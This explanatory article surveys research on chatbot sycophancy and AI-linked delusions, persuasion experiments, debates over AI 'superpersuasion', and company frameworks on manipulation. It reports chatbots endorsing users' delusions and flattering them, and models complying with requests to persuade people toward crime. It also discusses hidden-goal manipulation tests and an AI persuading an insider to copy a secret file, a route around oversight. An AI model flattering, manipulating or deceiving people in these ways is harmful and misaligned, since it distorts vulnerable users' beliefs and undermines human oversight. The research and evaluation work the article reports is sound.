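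In the severe cases that Sharma and colleagues describe, Claude wrote replies such as "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches or social media posts as proof of a plot. More often than not, it endorsed users' existing beliefs rather than inventing new ones. Most conversations escalated, and users rarely tested their ideas against reality. If this pattern is typical, the process has little specificity, because users supply most of the content and nobody steers it towards a chosen belief.

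In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Some said they believed it, and others acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. Sharma and colleagues regard this figure as a minimum, since people may never tell the chatbot what they did next. But each conversation was rated in isolation, so some of these users may have held the belief before the conversation began.

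Figures from health records are lower. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at an American medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had apparently made their symptoms worse.

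| Source | People or conversations counted | Share | About one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users in a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 1,400 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users in a week with signs of heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 670 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations with severe potential to distort reality | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations in which the user seemed to adopt a distorted belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |
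| Bergson and colleagues | Mental health patients whose notes describe chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 0.013% | 7,700 |

Bergson and colleagues wrote that their hospital figure agrees with OpenAI's, but the two measure different things. OpenAI counted people with possible symptoms, whatever the cause. The hospital figure counts only patients whose doctors recorded that a chatbot had played a part, and doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots.

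A Danish study has the same weakness. Researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Eleven of the cases involved delusions. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, believes these are "only the tip of the iceberg". The number of such notes in the records rose over time, which he attributes partly to staff becoming more aware of chatbots.

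### Cause, accelerant or coincidence

A chatbot might cause a delusion in a healthy person, worsen one that is already developing, or simply attract people who are unwell. It might do all three in different people.

Delusions have long featured the technology of their time. A 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them through invisible wires. Delusions about AI would therefore exist even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Bergson and colleagues found 28 patients with delusions about AI and no documented chatbot use, the same number as had chatbot-related worsening.

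They also sorted the 28 patients in the chatbot group by the part the chatbot had played. It had worsened existing symptoms in 18 and become the subject of the delusion in six. It had apparently set off symptoms in only three patients, who had previously been healthy, and one patient fitted no category. Most of the 28 had a psychiatric history. Twenty-five had taken psychiatric medication, and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital.

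However, 17 of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients who had used chatbots for ordinary things such as finding recipes. Many of the 28 had therefore been unwell before, but not psychotic. This fits the idea that chatbots are most dangerous early in an illness. But doctors may also ask more about a patient's recent life during a first episode, which would make chatbot use more likely to appear in the notes.

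Individual case reports show a similar mixture. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose manic psychosis was triggered by drugs. The chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradicted medical advice. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media was sending him coded messages. He began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only after treatment had started.

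Mehta and colleagues looked for signs of cause and effect in the order of messages in the same 19 people's logs. The chatbot's delusional messages helped to predict what the user wrote next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. This would not be expected if the chatbot only echoed its user. A model in which influence ran both ways fitted the logs better than one in which it ran only from the user to the chatbot.

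In this model, the influence of a single delusional message fades with each turn:

influence after t turns = β × e^(−λt)

Here β is the message's initial strength and λ is how fast it fades. Influence is measured in log-odds, where an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds that the next message will be delusional too. For a user's effect on the chatbot, β was 5.68 and λ was 1.51, compared with 1.25 and 0.86 for the chatbot's effect on the user. The influence of the user's message falls to 1.25 after one turn and 0.06 after three, while that of the chatbot's message falls to 0.53 and then 0.09. Users therefore had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, and its effect on them was weaker but lasted slightly longer.

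The most persistent effect was the chatbot's influence on itself. Its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds, on average, that it would write another. A language model takes the earlier conversation as input each time it replies, so its endorsement of a delusion affects its later replies.

This is better evidence than the fact that both sides wrote delusional things, but it does not prove that the chatbot changed anyone's mind. Oncoming mania or a sleepless night could make a user's messages stranger for hours, and the chatbot might pick up the change a little sooner than the model can detect it in the user. The method also measured what people wrote, which may not match how firmly they believed it. Mehta and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to test this directly by trying to produce delusions with a chatbot.

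### Experiments on flattery

Researchers can ethically test milder effects of sycophancy on healthy people. Cheng and colleagues first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts whose writers had been judged at fault by other users, but the models still endorsed the writers' actions in 51% of cases on average.

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight rounds of messages, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In related experiments with written scenarios, it made no difference whether people thought the reply came from an AI or a person.

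Those results compare two chatbots, so they don't show whether a sycophantic one is worse than none. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group with no chatbot. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, asked which way they were leaning, and then let some of them talk to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but it still moved people away from that leaning by 0.22 standard deviations. A version told to be more sycophantic moved them away from it by less, but did not make people more extreme than those with no chatbot.

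Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they were leaning. The likely explanation for the result is that even a flattering chatbot brought up useful points that people had missed. It can do that for an investment, but in a quarrel it has only one side's account, which may be why Cheng and colleagues found harm. Neither experiment included people with delusions or lasted beyond a single session, so neither tests what months of agreement do to someone who is becoming unwell.

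### Why chatbots agree, and what companies changed

This can happen without anyone intending it. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people often like agreement. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their view of reality, including those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. People enjoy this kind of influence, so they seldom resist it. They may like agreement only up to a point, though, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable.

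Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program developers use in training to predict which replies people will like. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts that invited harmful agreement. This neither raised nor substantially lowered the share of harmful replies, so in this test the training signal did not cause the problem or correct it.

OpenAI acknowledged sycophancy in its model GPT-4o in April 2025. That October it announced that it had retrained ChatGPT's default model, with advice from more than 170 clinicians, to avoid affirming beliefs with no basis in reality and to encourage users to turn to other people. OpenAI also added reminders to take breaks and began routing sensitive conversations to safer models. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, stopped offering open-ended role-play to people under 18.

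OpenAI estimates that replies breaking its guidelines fell by 65% in difficult mental health conversations and by about 80% in conversations showing emotional reliance, compared with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. On a set of deliberately hard mental health conversations, an automated test rated 92% of the new model's replies acceptable, up from 27%. Clinicians comparing it with GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesirable replies. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but all of the measures showed improvement.

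Evidence from outside OpenAI is mixed. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusional content in the GPT-5 conversations in their logs, though they had too few of these to compare GPT-5 reliably with GPT-4o. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, was more likely to challenge delusional ideas. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy.

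Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated, and found that the share with moderate or severe potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions rose during 2025, with a sharp increase around June. They could not say why. New models came out at about that time, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

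Most tests give a chatbot a simulated user and judge whether it replies well. Mehta and colleagues argue that companies should also test whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, since its own earlier messages did most to keep the delusions going. *DelusionEval* (2026) makes a related argument for testing chatbots on long, realistic conversations with vulnerable people.

All of OpenAI's improvements concern what the chatbot writes. The company gave no earlier figure to compare with its 0.07%, so we can't tell from its announcement whether fewer users now have symptoms. A company could find out by giving each more cautious model to a random half of its users first and comparing how many people in each half later show signs of psychosis. Nobody in the trial would get a more agreeable chatbot than the one they already had.

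## Whether there is a ceiling on influence

Chatbots have shifted opinions by about a dozen points in experiments, and a few long-term users have developed delusions that nobody intended. Neither finding shows what a far more capable AI could do. Some people think such an AI could find text or sounds that would be enough to make anyone do anything, much as Clarke's machine Ludwig searched for its melody.

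### The argument for arbitrary control

The argument has four premises:

1. A brain is a physical system, and its state, together with the signals reaching it, determines what a person does.
2. For any action a person's body can perform, some pattern of sights or sounds would trigger it.
3. A capable enough AI could find that pattern by searching.
4. The AI could deliver it through an ordinary channel, such as a chat window or a phone call.

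Few neuroscientists would dispute that brains are physical systems, but many physical systems can't be controlled. The weather obeys well-understood laws, yet tiny differences in the air grow until nobody can forecast a particular storm a month ahead, let alone cause one. People are easier to predict than storms, since they keep appointments and hold the same opinions for years. They aren't necessarily easier to steer, because stable opinions also tend to drift back after someone shifts them.

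The claim that every action has a trigger is harder to defend. If someone is able to pick up an axe, some state of their brain would make them do it, but it doesn't follow that anything they see or hear could produce that state. Signals from the eyes and ears pass through many stages of processing, where they mix with the person's memories and aims.

People who doubt there is a ceiling argue that attackers can find inputs that make an image-recognition network give almost any output they choose, and that a brain is a network too. But so far, the images and sentences that researchers have optimised for people have changed how strongly brain regions respond and biased some judgements about pictures, which are much weaker effects than triggering a chosen action.

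The American economist Bryan Caplan is confident that even the greatest intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he says. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are about 10⁴³ possible strings of ten words, but that doesn't guarantee that any of them would have this effect on a particular person.

Caplan's example favours his side because it combines a very short message with an act that almost everyone resists. A short message can make someone act drastically by changing what they believe. A parent told that their child is in hospital will walk out of a meeting, and a fraudster who imitates the child's voice may get the same parent to send money. Both messages work because the parent already wants to help the child. Getting a peaceful person to attack a stranger this way would take an elaborate false story, which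 the person could check against everything else they see and hear.

### Searching for the right input

An attacker can often copy an image-recognition network and read every connection in it, but nobody can do that with a living brain. A persuader sees only what the person says and does, and can't reset the person after a failed attempt, so the person remembers it and may be suspicious of the next one.

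A persuader also gets few attempts with any one person. Suppose people's ratings after a conversation have a standard deviation of 20 points, and one version of an argument raises them half a point more than another. A researcher would need about 25,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Holding all 50,000 with one person, at one a day, would take about 137 years.

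An AI with many users can learn from all of them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. A company that experimented on a million conversations each week could run about 20 such comparisons and keep the better version from each. It would mainly struggle to measure success, because it sees clicks, purchases and ratings but seldom learns what anyone believes. Researchers have got around this by surveying people before and after conversations and training a model on the results.

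What works on average may still fail on a particular person, just as an attack written for Windows will usually fail on Linux, even if both computers show the same picture. In experiments, chatbots with information about the user have been little more persuasive than those without it, but researchers gave them only a few facts and opinions. A chatbot that someone has confided in for a year would know far more, and nobody has tested how much more persuasive that would make it.

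### Narrow channels and the freedom to leave

Reading speed limits how much text an AI can use to persuade someone. In the contest with expert humans, the AI wrote some 1,800 words in a typical 14-minute conversation. Someone reading 240 words a minute would spend more than seven of those minutes reading them. An AI could perhaps write twice as much, but people couldn't read ten times as much in the same time.

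Each additional claim also seems to add less. Slowing the AI down cut its checkable claims by about two thirds and its effect by 4.2 percentage points. Across all the groups of persuaders, the effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. If the claims are the cause, doubling the AI's usual number would add only about 2.6 points. Voice or video might persuade people more than text does, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study of political messages that found only a small gain from video.

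People can also end a conversation with an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues add that logins and identity checks may keep an AI from reaching the people it is meant to persuade. People might also learn to dismiss arguments from a machine, but there is little sign of that so far.

The freedom to leave protects people less when they don't want to leave. Prisoners in Korea had to listen to their captors, but many chatbot users come back every day because the chatbot is useful or pleasant. Someone who relies on it for work, company and advice on money would find it hard to stop, even if they began to distrust it.

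### Levels of superpersuasion

People who argue about superpersuasion often mean different things by it. Some include bribery, blackmail and deception, while others mean conversation alone. Under the broader definition, an AI with money and secrets could clearly achieve a lot. A scale from an online debate about AI risk makes it easier to see where they disagree.

| Level | What the AI could do | Evidence so far |
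|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuade less well than a friend or a good salesman | AI has passed this level in short text conversations |
| 2. Ordinary human | Persuade as well as someone close to you who really wants something, or the best salesman at a local car dealer | AI beats skilled strangers in text; nobody has compared it with friends |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history, and give someone a cause to devote their life to | Untested |
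| 4a. Hypnotic, by scale | Do the same for very many people at once, with a different approach to each and a single goal | Untested |
| 4b. Truly hypnotic | Make people do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible | None |
| 5. Arbitrary control | Make a person do anything the body can do, such as moving an arm one inch at the sound of a tone | None |

The word "hypnotic" is misleading here, because real hypnosis works best on a responsive minority and mostly gets them to do things they don't mind doing. An AI might discover principles of suggestion that human hypnotists have missed, but hypnosis is weak evidence that such principles would work on unwilling people.

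Someone can believe that an AI could be superpersuasive without believing that it could make anyone believe or do whatever it wanted. The argument for superpersuasion is that salesmen, politicians and cult leaders win over different people, so an AI that could use whichever approach suited each listener best would be more persuasive than any of them, even if it invented no new techniques.

The contest with human experts supports part of this. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI, so even the best people had not reached the limit of what text can do. Within a group of human persuaders, the estimated standard deviation of their true effects was surprisingly small, at about 0.7 points, which suggests that personal skill makes little difference in a short text chat with a stranger. The researchers did not match persuaders to listeners, so they could not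 test whether good matches would have been much more persuasive.

Believers can also point out that an AI might not need to persuade most people. Suppose only one person in a thousand would do something dangerous at its request, such as copying a secret file. If the AI can approach 10,000 people who are able to do it, the chance that at least one agrees is about 99.995% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). If only 50 people have access to the file, the chance is about 5%. The risk depends on the most easily influenced people and on how many of them the AI can reach, so an average effect measured in a survey is a poor guide to it.

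Sceptics reply that intelligence helps only where a task leaves room for more skill. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player can only draw against a careful child, whereas chess programs are far better than any human. They think persuasion has a low limit, since listeners push back, circumstances change, and famous leaders often succeeded because people were already looking for someone like them. Believers answer that more intelligent people do better in most demanding fields. AI's lead over expert humans at persuasion supports the believers, although that lead disappeared when the AI had to write at human length and speed.

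### Adding up weekly conversations

Even a modest effect could grow if people had the same kind of conversation every week. The follow-up to the expert contest, in which the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months (about 43.5 weeks), gives a rough way to calculate how much. Suppose the effect fades by the same proportion each week. The share r that survives a week is then

r = (1.9 ÷ 12.9)^(1/43.5) ≈ 0.957

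so 4.3% is lost every week. Suppose also that each new conversation adds another 12.9 points to whatever remains of the earlier ones. The total rises until the weekly loss equals the weekly gain:

12.9 + 12.9r + 12.9r² + … = 12.9 ÷ (1 − r) ≈ 300

The effect would settle near 300 points on a 100-point scale. Someone who began at 50 would pass the top in the fifth week. At least one of the assumptions must therefore be wrong.

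The assumption of steady fading looks wrong. It implies that about 96% of the effect would remain after a week and 83% after a month, but Hackenburg and colleagues found only 36% to 42% remaining after a month in their 2025 experiments. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, a 2026 paper, reports an experiment in which a five-minute chat with a bot playing a supporter of the other party raised people's warmth towards that party by 9.75 points. Only about 21% of that effect remained after a week. The two studies used different chatbots and measured different attitudes, but both results suggest that most of the loss comes early.

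Even if the effect fades faster early on, the total is still too high. If 1.9 points are left after ten months, each of the 43 earlier conversations in that period should still contribute at least that much, or at least 82 points together. The latest conversation would bring the total to about 95, which is impossible for someone who started at 50. The sum fits on the scale only if the true ten-month figure is close to 0.4 points, the bottom of its plausible range. So the effect very probably saturates, with later conversations adding less than earlier ones.

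Experiments that test a single exposure cannot show where influence levels off. Suppose two people both start at 50 on a 100-point scale and move to 62.9 after one conversation. The first could eventually reach 100, and each conversation closes about 26% of the remaining distance to that limit. The second will never go above 65, and each conversation closes 86% of the remaining distance. If the effects did not fade, a second conversation would move the first person another 9.6 points and the second person only 1.8.

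Researchers have rarely tested the effect of more than one conversation. One exception is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), in which people judged whether items were true, with and without an AI's help, at the start and again two and four weeks later. The AI raised their accuracy by 22.4, 15.3 and 26.1 points in the three sessions, so its influence did not obviously weaken. But the gains didn't accumulate. When people judged items without the AI after talking to it, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. The study tested people's skill at judging what is true, and an AI that argued for the same opinion every week might have a different effect.

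A direct test would randomly assign people to have one, two, four, eight or sixteen weekly conversations with a chatbot about one issue, then measure their opinions several months later. If sixteen conversations did no more than four, researchers would have found a limit for that issue and that chatbot. They would also need to measure behaviour, because a rating can't go above 100 even if the person becomes more committed. Someone who rates a policy 100 might still refuse to spend an afternoon campaigning for it.

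### How AI companies define dangerous manipulation

Some AI companies have published rules that set thresholds of capability at which they add protections to a model. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI research division, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The current version of its rules, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets this threshold at a model able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", in a way likely to add to expected harm "at severe scale". Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

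The framework gives no number for "substantially", so it is unclear whether 12.9 points in a quarter of an hour would count. If a model reached the threshold, Google recommends protecting it against theft by insiders and well-funded criminal groups, because anyone who stole it could remove its safeguards. Google recommends nothing stricter because it expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly than harm from a weapon, for example, and thinks society could defend itself in other ways. That reasoning is sensible for propaganda but weaker when an AI needs to persuade only one person with access to something dangerous.

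Google also sets alert thresholds below the main one, to give itself time to react before a model reaches the main threshold. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the experiments, nine studies of public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the goal but not the techniques, and told it not to deceive anyone. They compared both with a control condition, and measured separately how often the model used manipulative techniques and whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed. A model could use manipulative techniques often and still have little effect on people.

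Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its tests of its own models on these evaluations. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than a comparison without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models, and it stayed below the alert threshold. Google published a safety report for its newest flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, in 2026. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Google's list of the thresholds that it can't rule out the model approaching. The list includes cyberattacks, biological weapons and evading human oversight, but not manipulation. Mowshowitz also complains that he often couldn't tell what the report's scores meant.

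xAI tests for manipulation in a much simpler way. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) warns that models with superhuman skill at manipulating beliefs could spread disinformation on a large scale. Its only test is a game called MakeMeSay, in which the model has 15 turns to get another AI model to say a secret word without using the word itself. Grok 4.20 won 8% of the games, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4, and xAI concluded that its persuasive abilities posed no significant risk.

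A low score on the game is almost no evidence about the danger xAI describes, because tricking a chatbot into saying a word is a different skill from persuading a person. Grok 4.20 was one of the six models in the contest that beat debaters and canvassers at changing real people's opinions.

In April 2025 OpenAI, unlike Google, stopped checking models for persuasion and manipulation before release and kept only monitoring afterwards, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Monitoring lets a company follow people who have talked to a chatbot for months, which most experiments don't do. But the company can detect a slow, harmful effect this way only after it has reached users.

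Companies can also make models safer by training them to refuse to manipulate people, however capable of it the models are. This doesn't require knowing where the ceiling on influence is. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, found that many leading models had readily complied when simply asked to persuade people to commit a crime. On retesting, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved and Google's had become worse.
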